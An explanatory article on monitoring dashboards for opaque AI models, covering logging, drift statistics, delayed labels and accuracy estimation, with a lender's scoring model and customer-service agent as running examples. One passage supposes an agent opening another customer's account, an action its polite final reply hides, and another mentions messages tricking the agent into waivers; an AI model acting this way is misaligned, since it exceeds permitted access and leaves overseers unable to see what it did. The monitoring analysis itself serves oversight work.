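# Monitoring dashboards for black-box AI: what they can and cannot reveal about opaque decisions

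## What a monitoring dashboard is and what it records

A monitoring dashboard for artificial intelligence (AI) is software that collects records from a model in everyday use, calculates summary figures from them and shows these to the people responsible for the model. Banks use dashboards to monitor credit-scoring models, hospitals use them for models that predict which patients will get worse, and many kinds of companies use them for customer-facing chatbots and other language-model systems. Most dashboards also raise an alarm when a figure leaves a preset range, and some pass individual cases to a human reviewer.

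Model monitoring grew out of software operations, where engineers track whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how often it fails. A learned model needs further checks because it can stay online and return a well-formed answer to every request while the answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic setup, in which a monitor captures the model's inputs and predictions, calculates metrics from them and flags deviations from expected behaviour.

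### Two senses of "black box"

A black-box model is one that its overseer can observe only through inputs and outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for a human to comprehend from models that are proprietary, and adds that some are both. If a complicated model is open to inspection, the overseer at least knows which variables go in and what form the model takes, and can try to analyse its parts. When a company keeps a simple model secret, the overseer may not even be able to send it test cases. Rudin's example of a probably simple but secret model is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Secrecy also gives a model's owner a reason to add variables, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a model that used only a handful.

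A more basic source of complexity is how machine learning works. Developers choose the general architecture, such as a neural network or a decision tree, and training then sets the parameters. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that developers have only limited influence on how the system solves its problem. A developer can therefore have every parameter in a model and still be unable to explain what they mean, and a customer who buys access to the model has even less information.

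A decision is opaque when the overseer cannot see what it was actually based on inside the model. Opacity therefore depends on who is examining the decision. For example, a vendor's engineers may be able to list the components of a credit score that the bank using it sees only as a three-digit number.

### One decision, from log entry to correction

A lender might score 100,000 loan applications a month with a model it bought from a vendor. It sends each application to the vendor's service, gets back a score, and refuses anyone who scores below 600. It might also run a language-model agent, which is a language model that can call software tools and carry out several steps in a row. To handle a customer case, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the account, retrieves the relevant policy, waives a fee or declines to, and writes the reply.

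The lender receives about 3,300 applications a day, too many for anyone to look at each one. For each application, the system logs the applicant's data, the score and the decision. Overnight, the dashboard calculates an indicator from the day's entries, in this case the share of applications approved. That share has stayed near 60 percent for months, and the lender has set an alarm threshold of three percentage points on either side. One Tuesday the share reaches 64 percent, and the dashboard alerts an analyst. She breaks the figure down by where the applications came from and finds that the whole rise comes from one partner website, which supplies a tenth of the volume. The model now approves nearly all of that website's customers. She finds in the log entries that the partner has started sending annual income in a field that the model reads as monthly. The lender fixes the conversion and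 rescores the affected applications.

Whether a fault triggers such an alarm depends on how many applications it affects. Chance alone typically moves a 60 percent share of 3,300 applications by a little under one point from day to day, so a jump of four points stands out. If the partner had supplied one percent of the volume, the same fault would have moved the indicator by only 0.4 points. No alarm would have sounded, and about 13 people a day would have received loans that the model would otherwise have refused. A single wrong decision moves the share by 0.03 points, so indicators of this type can look normal on a day when an individual decision is wrong.

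*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a newer review by much the same team, divides the process into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Detection and notification are largely automated, while people still choose what to watch and investigate what an alert means. The automated responses in the literature are mainly guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable output, and automatic retraining of the model. Neither would have helped the lender, because the output looked acceptable and retraining would have fitted the model to bad income data.

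For the agent, each log entry has to be a trace, which records its messages, its tool calls and their results, and any visible written reasoning. This reasoning, called the "chain of thought", is the text a language model produces while working towards an answer. The final reply alone is weak evidence of what the agent did, because an agent can loop, call tools it does not need, or finish only part of the task. It can also reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Suppose the agent opens another customer's account to look for a precedent, then grants the customer the fee waiver she was due and sends her a polite, accurate letter. The letter would not show that the agent had opened the other account.

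### What did it do, was it right, and why?

An overseer can ask three questions about any decision, and each needs different evidence. For example, an applicant might score 580 and be refused.

If the log is complete, the lender can look up within seconds which input the model received, which version of the model was used, and that the score was 580 and the cut-off 600.

Checking whether the model was right requires a label, the true outcome of the case. A granted loan gets its label months or years later, when the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and a refused application never gets one because there is no loan to repay. The agent's cases have a related problem, since a customer who never writes back may be satisfied or may have given up. Dashboards therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the missing labels. For example, a dashboard can show a shift in the distribution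 of scores the same day, but Naveed and colleagues caution that such a shift does not by itself establish that predictions have become less accurate.

Explaining the decision means identifying what it was actually based on. The lender can do part of this from its own files, since its policy sets the cut-off at 600 and this applicant scored 580. The opaque part is why the vendor's model produced 580 rather than 620.

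Evidence that a model is reliable overall does not show that a particular decision is correct or that the reason for it is acceptable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out the view that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. That seems correct. With enough repaid and defaulted loans on file, the lender can learn that 10 of every 100 borrowers at 620 default, and that this figure holds steady from year to year, without knowing how the model arrives at the score. But it cannot tell in advance which 10 will default, so the figure does not show that any particular approval at 620 is correct. The lender has no such figure of its own for applicants at 580, because it refuses everyone with that score. Even when a prediction is correct, the reason behind it may be objectionable. An applicant who would indeed have defaulted may have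 scored badly because of her postcode, which may matter a good deal to a regulator or a court.

### What the log holds and what it lacks

The table lists the main fields that logs for the lender's two systems should contain, based on the three questions, and the gaps that most often make those fields less useful.

| Field | Scoring model | Customer-service agent | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Application data exactly as the model received them | Customer's message, prompt, retrieved documents | Prompt and documents absent |
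| Output | Score and final decision | Reply and actions taken | No record of the rules applied after the model's output |
| Version | Model version, cut-off, settings | Model, prompt and tool versions | Vendor changes the model without notice |
| Trace | Data checks and business rules along the way | Every tool call and result, any visible reasoning | Reasoning withheld, steps at other firms |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted or changed, with reason | Accepted or changed, with reason | Reason missing |
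| Outcome | Repaid or defaulted | Complaint reopened, waiver reversed | Late, or never available |

Many organisations record much less. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that enterprise systems often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration, the thresholds and the post-processing. Those are the items that someone would need in order to reconstruct a contested result. Vendors update and replace hosted models, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn, and without version records it can be impossible to say which configuration produced a given refusal. (An organisation can look for silent changes by resending fixed test cases, but that is a separate exercise from logging.)

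Agents make the record harder to assemble. A vendor may return the final answer but withhold the written reasoning or supply only a summary of it. Tool calls may run on the servers of several companies, each with its own log. Participants in 2025 workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the workshop results and adds that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of many interacting agents at one instant.

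There are also good reasons to keep less. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and vendors make privacy commitments to business customers that prevent them from sharing information. A fuller log increases the privacy risk. It would also leave one of the three questions open, because even a perfect record of every step contains only the inputs and outputs, not the computation between them. How much an agent's written reasoning adds depends on whether it reflects that computation, which logging the text does not establish.

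### When the body that must explain has no explanation

A refused loan applicant will ask the lender for reasons, and the lender may have none beyond the score. In a German case, a lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-information company. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the elements behind the score or their weights. It also said that its contractual partners made the lending decisions.

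The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). EU data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The German court that referred the case reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman this information, and the lender could not supply it "because it does not have it". According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's summary, the CJEU noted the same gap in protection. It also relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and held that SCHUFA itself had to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

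The ruling moves a legal duty towards the company that holds the information, though the lender's log still contains a score and no reasons. Credit scoring involves a fairly simple chain of two firms, but Jankov and Piernot describe decisions that emerge from a model provider, a cloud provider, a software supplier and the company using the system, any of which may hold part of the evidence.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, acknowledges that a bank, like the lender here, may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Sound practice still includes learning what one can about the model's design, monitoring it continuously and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The last two let a bank check whether the model is right without seeing inside it. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and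 it excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. It would therefore apply to the lender's scoring model but offer no specific guidance on its agent. Separate laws require human review of certain decisions.

### NIST's six categories

Credit risk is one area of AI monitoring. A broader overview by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026, sorts the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories. The right-hand column gives examples for the lender.

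| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Approval share, later default rate |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response time of the vendor's scoring service |
| Human factors | Output quality and transparency to the people involved | Override rate: the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer changes |
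| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Messages that try to trick the agent into a waiver |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether each refusal has the record the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Access to credit across a region |

To develop the categories, NIST staff first drafted a scheme from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), asked each for its own scheme, and combined the results with theirs into a first draft. Three workshops followed in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 attendees from NIST's AI consortium. Participants in the largest workshop proposed their own categories before seeing the draft and criticising it. Two reviewers coded the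 workshop statements by theme, and the set of papers grew to 87. The attendance figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250.

The number six has little significance, because the instruction to the language models suggested about six categories, and the authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. They present the list of unsolved problems as their main contribution. It includes late or missing labels as an obstacle to functionality monitoring, and the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, including its reasoning, as a gap across all six categories. None of the categories is mainly about why a model decided as it did, though human factors comes closest because it includes a reference to transparency.

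### How much testing the monitors have had

In a 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence that monitoring dashboards find faults. From 7,186 search results and a citation search, they selected 94 sources. Of these, 37 were academic and 57 were "gray" literature, mainly the websites of monitoring tools, along with preprints and blogs. Seventy-eight of the 94 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Among those 78, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on fixed datasets or in other controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

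These numbers are low, and they are more striking because the team included an approach only if practitioners had built or used it, or if there was evidence of real deployment. The count therefore excludes laboratory methods that nobody has tried in practice. However, 42 of the 45 unevaluated entries are gray literature, and sources such as product websites are unlikely to report controlled trials. Some vendors may have run tests that they have not published. They mostly publish adoption figures. One reports more than 4,000 teams as users, and another reports more than 10 billion monitored predictions. A buyer cannot learn from such figures how many faults the tool caught or missed.

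The evidence is thinnest for systems like the lender's agent. Fifty sources in the review cover generative AI, and 46 of them are gray literature, including 33 tool websites. Scoring models have a longer academic record, but it deals far more with detecting a change than with finding where it began. Locating the root cause is the most commonly reported challenge, raised by 31 of the 94 sources, and few of the approaches directly help with it. This is partly because no source monitors all five of the layers into which the review divides a working system (data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the serving infrastructure and the surrounding application). The lender's income error began in data preparation and became visible in the model. An analyst whose tool recorded only scores and decisions would have seen the approval share rise but would have had no income field to check.

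## Detecting changes in what goes in and what comes out

Many dashboard indicators don't require data on true outcomes. They compare the cases a model receives now, or the scores it returns, with those from an earlier period, and trigger an alarm if the difference is large. Engineers call this change drift. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that banks use drift measures to check a scoring model to some extent before the outcomes are known.

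Let X be a case's inputs and Y its true outcome. Input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that arrive. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts treating more young adults, P(X) changes. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, P(Y|X) changes, because a five-year-old with the same record is now at higher risk.

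Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) add label shift in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Label shift happens when an outcome becomes more common but the cases with that outcome look the same as before, as with flu in winter. The shift usually shows up in the inputs too, since more flu patients means more patients with a fever.

### From a log to a distance

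Drift detection starts with choosing reference data, usually the data used to build the model or data from a month when it worked well. This choice determines what counts as normal. If the lender compares each month only with the one before, a slow change may never trigger an alarm. Comparing each month with data from ten years ago may trigger alarms constantly.

The lender then sorts the cases into bins, for example by score. Using too few bins hides changes within each bin, but using too many leaves so few cases in each that the results mostly reflect chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give 10 to 20 bins as typical for credit risk and recommend at least five expected cases in each, or ten to be cautious.

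Next comes a distance between the two sets of bins. The most common one in banking is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of cases in bin i in the reference period, pᵢ is the share now, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose the lender chose its four score bins so that each held 25 percent of applicants in the reference month, and the shares are now 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent.

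| Score bin | Reference | Now | Difference | ln(now / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 | +0.336 | 0.034 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.105 |

Each bin's contribution to PSI is positive or zero, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. PSI ignores the order of the bins. If the shares had moved the other way, with 35 percent of applicants in the lowest bin and 15 percent in the highest, PSI would still be 0.105, although the lender's applicants would be much riskier. As du Pisanie and colleagues note, PSI becomes infinite if a bin has cases in one period but none in the other, and analysts usually merge such a bin with its neighbour.

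The last step is to compare the distance with a threshold. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The lender's PSI of 0.105 falls just inside the middle band.

### Two alternatives to PSI

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works without bins. For every possible value, the analyst calculates the share of each sample at or below it, and the KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares. In the lender's example, 50 percent of the reference applicants were in the two lowest bins and 35 percent of current applicants are. That gap of 0.15 is the largest at any bin boundary, so the KS distance is at least 0.15. A formula converts the distance and the sample sizes into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. The test is common in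 commercial products. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), for example, describes a monitoring service that uses a variant of it.

The KS test handles one variable at a time, so a dashboard typically applies it to each input separately. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that this misses drift that affects only the correlations between inputs. For example, the lender's applicants might have the same incomes and request the same loan amounts as before, but with the largest requests now coming from the people with the lowest incomes. Single-variable tests would miss this change because neither input has changed on its own.

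Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. The analyst chooses a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two cases are. She calculates the average similarity of pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the current sample, and mixed pairs with one case from each. If mixed pairs are less alike than pairs from the same sample, the two samples differ. The method also suits text, which has no natural bins. The lender could convert each customer message to its agent into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and compare the lists. According to Dolin and colleagues, MMD is effective on data with many variables but needs a suitable kernel. A kernel that mostly responds to message length, for instance, could miss a change in what customers complain about.

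### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

The PSI cut-offs come from a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, the earliest known source for the index. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) report that Lewis gave the two values in an example, without tying them to a defined size of change or to sampling error. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) found that practitioners use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

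The false-alarm rate can be calculated. If nothing has changed, PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n), where B is the number of bins and m and n are the two sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked this in 10,000 simulations with ten bins and 500 cases per sample, and got an average PSI of 0.0183, where the formula gives 0.0180. For the lender's four bins, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.039 one time in 20 if each month has 400 applicants. With 100,000 applicants a month, that threshold falls to 0.00016. The observed 0.105 is hundreds of times larger, so at that volume the change is real. With only about 150 applicants a month, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.105 or more roughly one time in 20.

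A fixed cut-off therefore means different things depending on the number of cases. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 cases, ten bins and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in about 24 percent of samples, which is clearly a defect. With 500 cases and a moderate change (a true value of 0.1), it almost never reached 0.25. This is less serious, because an accurate estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. The problem there is that nobody has shown that a change starts to matter at 0.25.

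The lender's income error shows how much can happen below the cut-offs. With two bins, approved and refused, the rise in the approval share from 60 to 64 percent gives a PSI of 0.007. That is several times what chance would explain on a day with 3,300 applications, and less than a tenth of the lower cut-off. (Other distances need their own cut-offs. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of PSI that tolerates a bin left empty in one period, is about an eighth as large for small changes, so the four-bin example would give only 0.013.)

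### A change that input statistics cannot detect

Better thresholds do not help with pure concept drift, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Imagine two versions of next month in which the same 100,000 people apply to the lender with the same data. In the first, 10 of every 100 borrowers who score 620 default, as before. In the second, a downturn that the application form does not capture raises this to 20. The lender's input log is identical in both versions, so any statistic calculated from it is identical too, and an alarm based on that log would sound in both versions or in neither.

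The model's score is calculated from the inputs, so the argument also covers score distributions, approval shares and the model's stated confidence. Solozobov (2026) generalizes the argument in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. A monitoring statistic T(X) is a function of the inputs, so its distribution depends only on P(X). If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the chance of an alarm remains at the ordinary false-alarm rate, and neither more data nor a more sophisticated statistic changes that.

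In practice, concept drift often occurs alongside a change in the inputs. A downturn that raises defaults may also change who applies for loans, and a drift monitor may detect that change. But the monitor is measuring the new mix of applicants, and the size of the shift it reports need not be related to the rise in defaults.

Solozobov tested the argument on 1,370,742 loans that the US lending platform Lending Club granted between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple scoring model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on each later year's loans: PSI for the scores, PSI for the inputs, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are) and a KS distance for the model's confidence. Solozobov injected three kinds of change, which grew stronger over the years. The first added random noise to three inputs, including income. The second added the same noise and also flipped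 the recorded outcome, from repaid to defaulted or the reverse, for 2 to 20 percent of loans. The third left the inputs unchanged and flipped the outcome for 3 to 25 percent of loans.

| Injected change | Score PSI | Input PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
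| 25% of outcomes flipped only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

In every year, flipping outcomes alone left all four readings unchanged, and flipping them as well as adding noise had the same effect as adding noise alone. This result was guaranteed because the monitors do not use outcomes as input. Solozobov therefore calls the test a structural verification, meaning a check that the software does not leak outcomes into the monitors. The test illustrates the proof but adds no independent evidence for it.

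The row without any injected change is more informative about practice. Lending Club's borrowers changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 onwards. Adding heavy noise to the inputs could not trigger an alarm that was already on, and in 2013 it moved two of the four readings, entropy and confidence, slightly back towards normal. Few lenders would keep a 2008 model and a 2008 reference for a decade, but this stress test shows how an outdated reference can make an alarm useless.

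### Significant but harmless

With large samples, drift tests also fail in the opposite way, by flagging harmless changes. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three models that forecast retail sales for individual products and locations. Actual sales were available after seven days, so the team could compare the drift readings with the forecast errors. Every KS test was highly significant, but the errors stayed stable.

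The KS test flags very small changes in large samples because the distance needed for significance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a distance of 0.0033 is significant at the 5 percent level, and with 13.5 million, 0.0005 is enough. On one day the team measured a distance of 0.065 in the forecasts, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, and judged that it made no operational difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a simpler example. If the share of men among 100,000 clients moves from 50 to 50.5 percent, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, although few analysts would call the client base unstable.

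The sales study covered at most a few weeks in March 2022, and accuracy never fell during that time. It shows that significant drift can be harmless, but not whether the drift readings would have given a warning if the forecasts had got worse.

One remedy is to test whether a change exceeds a tolerable size instead of whether there is any change. In the method of Potgieter and colleagues, a bank sets its own tolerance, for example a shift of no more than five percentage points in any risk category. The alarm threshold is then calculated from that tolerance, the sample size and the number of categories. The bank can also estimate how such a shift would change its expected default rate. This estimate assumes that the default rate within each category stays the same, so it is valid only if there is no concept drift.

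### Sequential tests for harmful change

Two newer methods aim to raise an alarm only when the model's errors get worse. Both are sequential, meaning they update after every case and limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. An analyst who instead runs an ordinary test at the 5 percent level every day will get a false alarm about once every 20 days.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use estimated errors to monitor a model's accuracy before true outcomes are known. They train a second model on past cases with known outcomes to predict how wrong the first model will be. On further labelled cases, they choose a cut-off in predicted error that separates cases with large errors from the rest. In live use, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen. The second model does not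 have to predict the exact error well, because it only has to rank most cases with large errors above most of the others.

The guarantee against false alarms applies only if cases that the second model wrongly flags do not become more common in live use. In the team's own experiments, this condition held only about half the time, although the violations were small, often less than one percentage point. A company that doesn't know the outcomes of its live cases cannot check the condition on its own live data.

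The team also tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model on one state's 2014 data and applied it to other states and years. About 2 percent of the alarms were false, but the method caught only 48 percent of the harmful changes. On health-survey data, it caught 74 percent of harmful changes, and 4 percent of its alarms were false. An older method called Detectron caught 98 percent on the same data, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. The proof about concept drift also applies here. The second model calculates its error estimates from the inputs, so they do not change if borrowers with unchanged data start to default more often.

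WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, avoids this blind spot by using true outcomes. As each outcome arrives, WATCH ranks the model's error on that case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. WATCH starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the ranks will be uneven. Without a change, the bets gain nothing on average and the stake has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of change.

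To avoid alarms about harmless input drift, WATCH runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When this monitor detects a change, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, for example, WATCH would compare the model's errors on them mainly with its errors on earlier young patients. If the main alarm still sounds, WATCH attributes it to concept drift unless the input monitor has also reacted, in which case it concludes that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. This rule can mistake concept drift for extreme input drift when the inputs have also changed mildly.

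In tests on three datasets with artificial concept drift, WATCH needed on average about 115 to 190 cases to detect the change, compared with roughly 475 to 810 for an earlier sequential test with similar false-alarm control. These were cases with known outcomes, which the sales forecasters would have within days but the lender would have only after years.

The false-alarm guarantee requires that the weights be correct, which in practice means estimating them well, and that new cases not depend on the order in which earlier ones arrived. The first four versions of the paper omitted the second condition, which made a central theorem false. The authors found the omission while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. They report that the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested, so the experimental results stand.

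### What an alarm implies about the model's reasons

A drift alarm reveals almost nothing about why a model decides as it does, and it does not identify the cause of the drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scoring model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new credit company then checks the whole population for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to everybody's file. The model now scores many people as riskier although their finances are unchanged. The drift statistic would look the same if the lender had attracted riskier customers, so an analyst has to investigate to tell the two apart.

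An input-drift alarm signals a change in the applicants. As long as the vendor has not altered the model, an applicant with the same data receives the same score as before the alarm, for the same reasons.

If the scores drift while the inputs stay the same, something in the calculation has probably changed, such as a new model version that the vendor did not announce, because a fixed model that receives the same mix of inputs must return the same mix of scores. This inference holds only if the dashboard tracks all the inputs and their combinations. In one of the sales datasets that Eck and colleagues monitored, the forecasts shifted noticeably on 14 March, but the monitored inputs did not visibly change and accuracy did not fall. The cause may have been an input, or a combination of inputs, that nobody was tracking.

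Even then, the lender would learn only that the calculation had changed, not what it now depends on. If one model relied on income and another on postcode, they could refuse different people and still produce identical score distributions, giving a PSI of zero.

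## Estimating accuracy before the true outcomes are known

Before the true outcomes are known, a dashboard can show an estimate of the model's error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. The main methods use the model's stated confidence or the disagreement between several models, and each works only for certain kinds of change in the data.

### Late, missing and altered labels

The delay before a label arrives depends on the decision. Solozobov puts it at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud, where someone first has to settle a dispute or finish an investigation, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A lender handling 100,000 applications a month would make at least 1.2 million decisions before its first loans matured. Organisations sometimes substitute an earlier outcome. Dolin and colleagues give the example of hospitals that count readmissions within 30 days instead of 90 days, and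 warn that such substitutes can add noise or become less reliable over time.

Other labels never arrive, because the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him, and released defendants are not a random sample. Similarly, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate a credit model is for all applicants.

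In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) counted 390,644 applications to Lending Club in 2012 but found repayment outcomes for only 53,367. None of the 180,903 applications with a recorded credit score below the platform's minimum of 660 led to a loan. Mansouri compared three models by their average loss on the worst 5 percent of predictions, where the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Among borrowers, a model that gave defaults double weight in training did best, with an average loss of 0.661. In Mansouri's estimate for all applicants, the same model did worst, with 0.813 against 0.733 for the best model. That estimate extends a pattern found among borrowers to people unlike any of them, so it is weak evidence about which model is best for all applicants, but it does show that a ranking based on borrowers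 alone may not hold for applicants.

Retraining on accepted cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case turns out well. Each round of retraining then favours the most extreme setting available, however far it is from the right one.

A decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent risk of returning to hospital, its predictions prompt nurses to visit them at home, and only 15 return. A dashboard would show that the model predicted twice as many readmissions as occurred, although 30 patients might have returned without the visits. The labels are complete, but they record outcomes after the visits. Dolin and colleagues warn that a model can wrongly treat the effect of such extra care as lower risk.

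Medicine also has selective labels, because treatment can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the rest, the researchers rely on experts' guesses about what would have happened, which they acknowledge are imperfect.

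### Average Thresholded Confidence

Many classifiers, which are models that assign each case to a category, also return a confidence for each answer. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) uses these values to estimate the error rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, designed it to work with a black-box model. It needs only the model's outputs and a set of older cases with known labels, called validation cases, that played no part in training. The method has two equations:

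(1) share of validation cases with s(x) < t = share of validation cases that the model gets wrong

(2) estimated error rate now = share of current cases with s(x) < t

Here s(x) is the confidence score for case x, and t is a threshold. The score can be the probability that the model gives to its chosen category, or the negative entropy, which also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other categories.

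Suppose the lender also has a model that routes each customer message to one of several teams. On 5,000 validation messages, the model chose the wrong team 400 times, an error rate of 8 percent. The lender sets the threshold at 0.62 so that 400 of the 5,000 validation messages have a confidence below it. This month, 1,300 of 10,000 messages have a confidence below 0.62, so the estimated error rate is 13 percent.

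The 400 validation messages below the threshold are not necessarily the 400 that the model got wrong, because the method only matches the two counts. The estimate therefore applies to the month as a whole and does not identify which messages were misrouted.

A simpler method takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy, so an average of 92 percent implies an error rate of 8 percent. This is unreliable because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. On versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, in which people had gathered or drawn the pictures differently, ATC's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Across their tests, ATC was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

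The estimate was less accurate when a familiar category contained unfamiliar members, such as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds had to recognise others. On one set of animal photos, its average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 percentage points. A lender that enters a new market may face a similar change.

ATC can also fail without any change in its readings. Suppose the lender moves all disputes about card fees from its accounts team to its cards team. These disputes make up 12 percent of messages, and the model had routed all of them correctly before the move. Customers write the same messages as before, and the model returns the same answers with the same confidence, so the share below the threshold and the estimated error rate both stay at 8 percent. The true error rate rises to 20 percent, because the 12 percent now go to the wrong team on top of the original errors. This is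 pure concept drift, which no statistic calculated from the inputs can detect.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the old cases, including their labels, and everything about the new inputs. She can determine every model's accuracy on the new cases if and only if this information, together with her assumptions about how the data changed, leaves only one possible P(Y|X) for those cases.

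One half of the proof is arithmetic. If she knows which inputs arrive and how likely each outcome is for each input, she can calculate how often any model will be right. For the other half, suppose two versions of P(Y|X) fit everything she knows. Some applicants are more likely to default in version A than in version B. A model that predicts default for exactly those applicants, and repayment for everyone else, is right more often in version A. She cannot tell which version is true, so she cannot determine that model's accuracy.

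Either of two common assumptions leaves only one possible error rate. The first is covariate shift, where the inputs drift but P(Y|X) does not change, and the second is label shift, where only the frequency of the outcomes changes. Garg and colleagues use a numerical input whose values form two overlapping bell curves to show that the same data can imply different error rates under the two assumptions. A yes-or-no input gives the same result with simpler numbers.

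Suppose a hospital model predicts flu for every patient with a fever and for nobody else. In the reference month, 270 of 1,000 patients had a fever. This month 550 of 1,000 do. There may be a flu outbreak, in which case 90 percent of flu patients and 20 percent of other patients have a fever, as before. Or the hospital could have opened a fever clinic that attracts more patients with fevers, in which case a third of patients with a fever have flu, as before.

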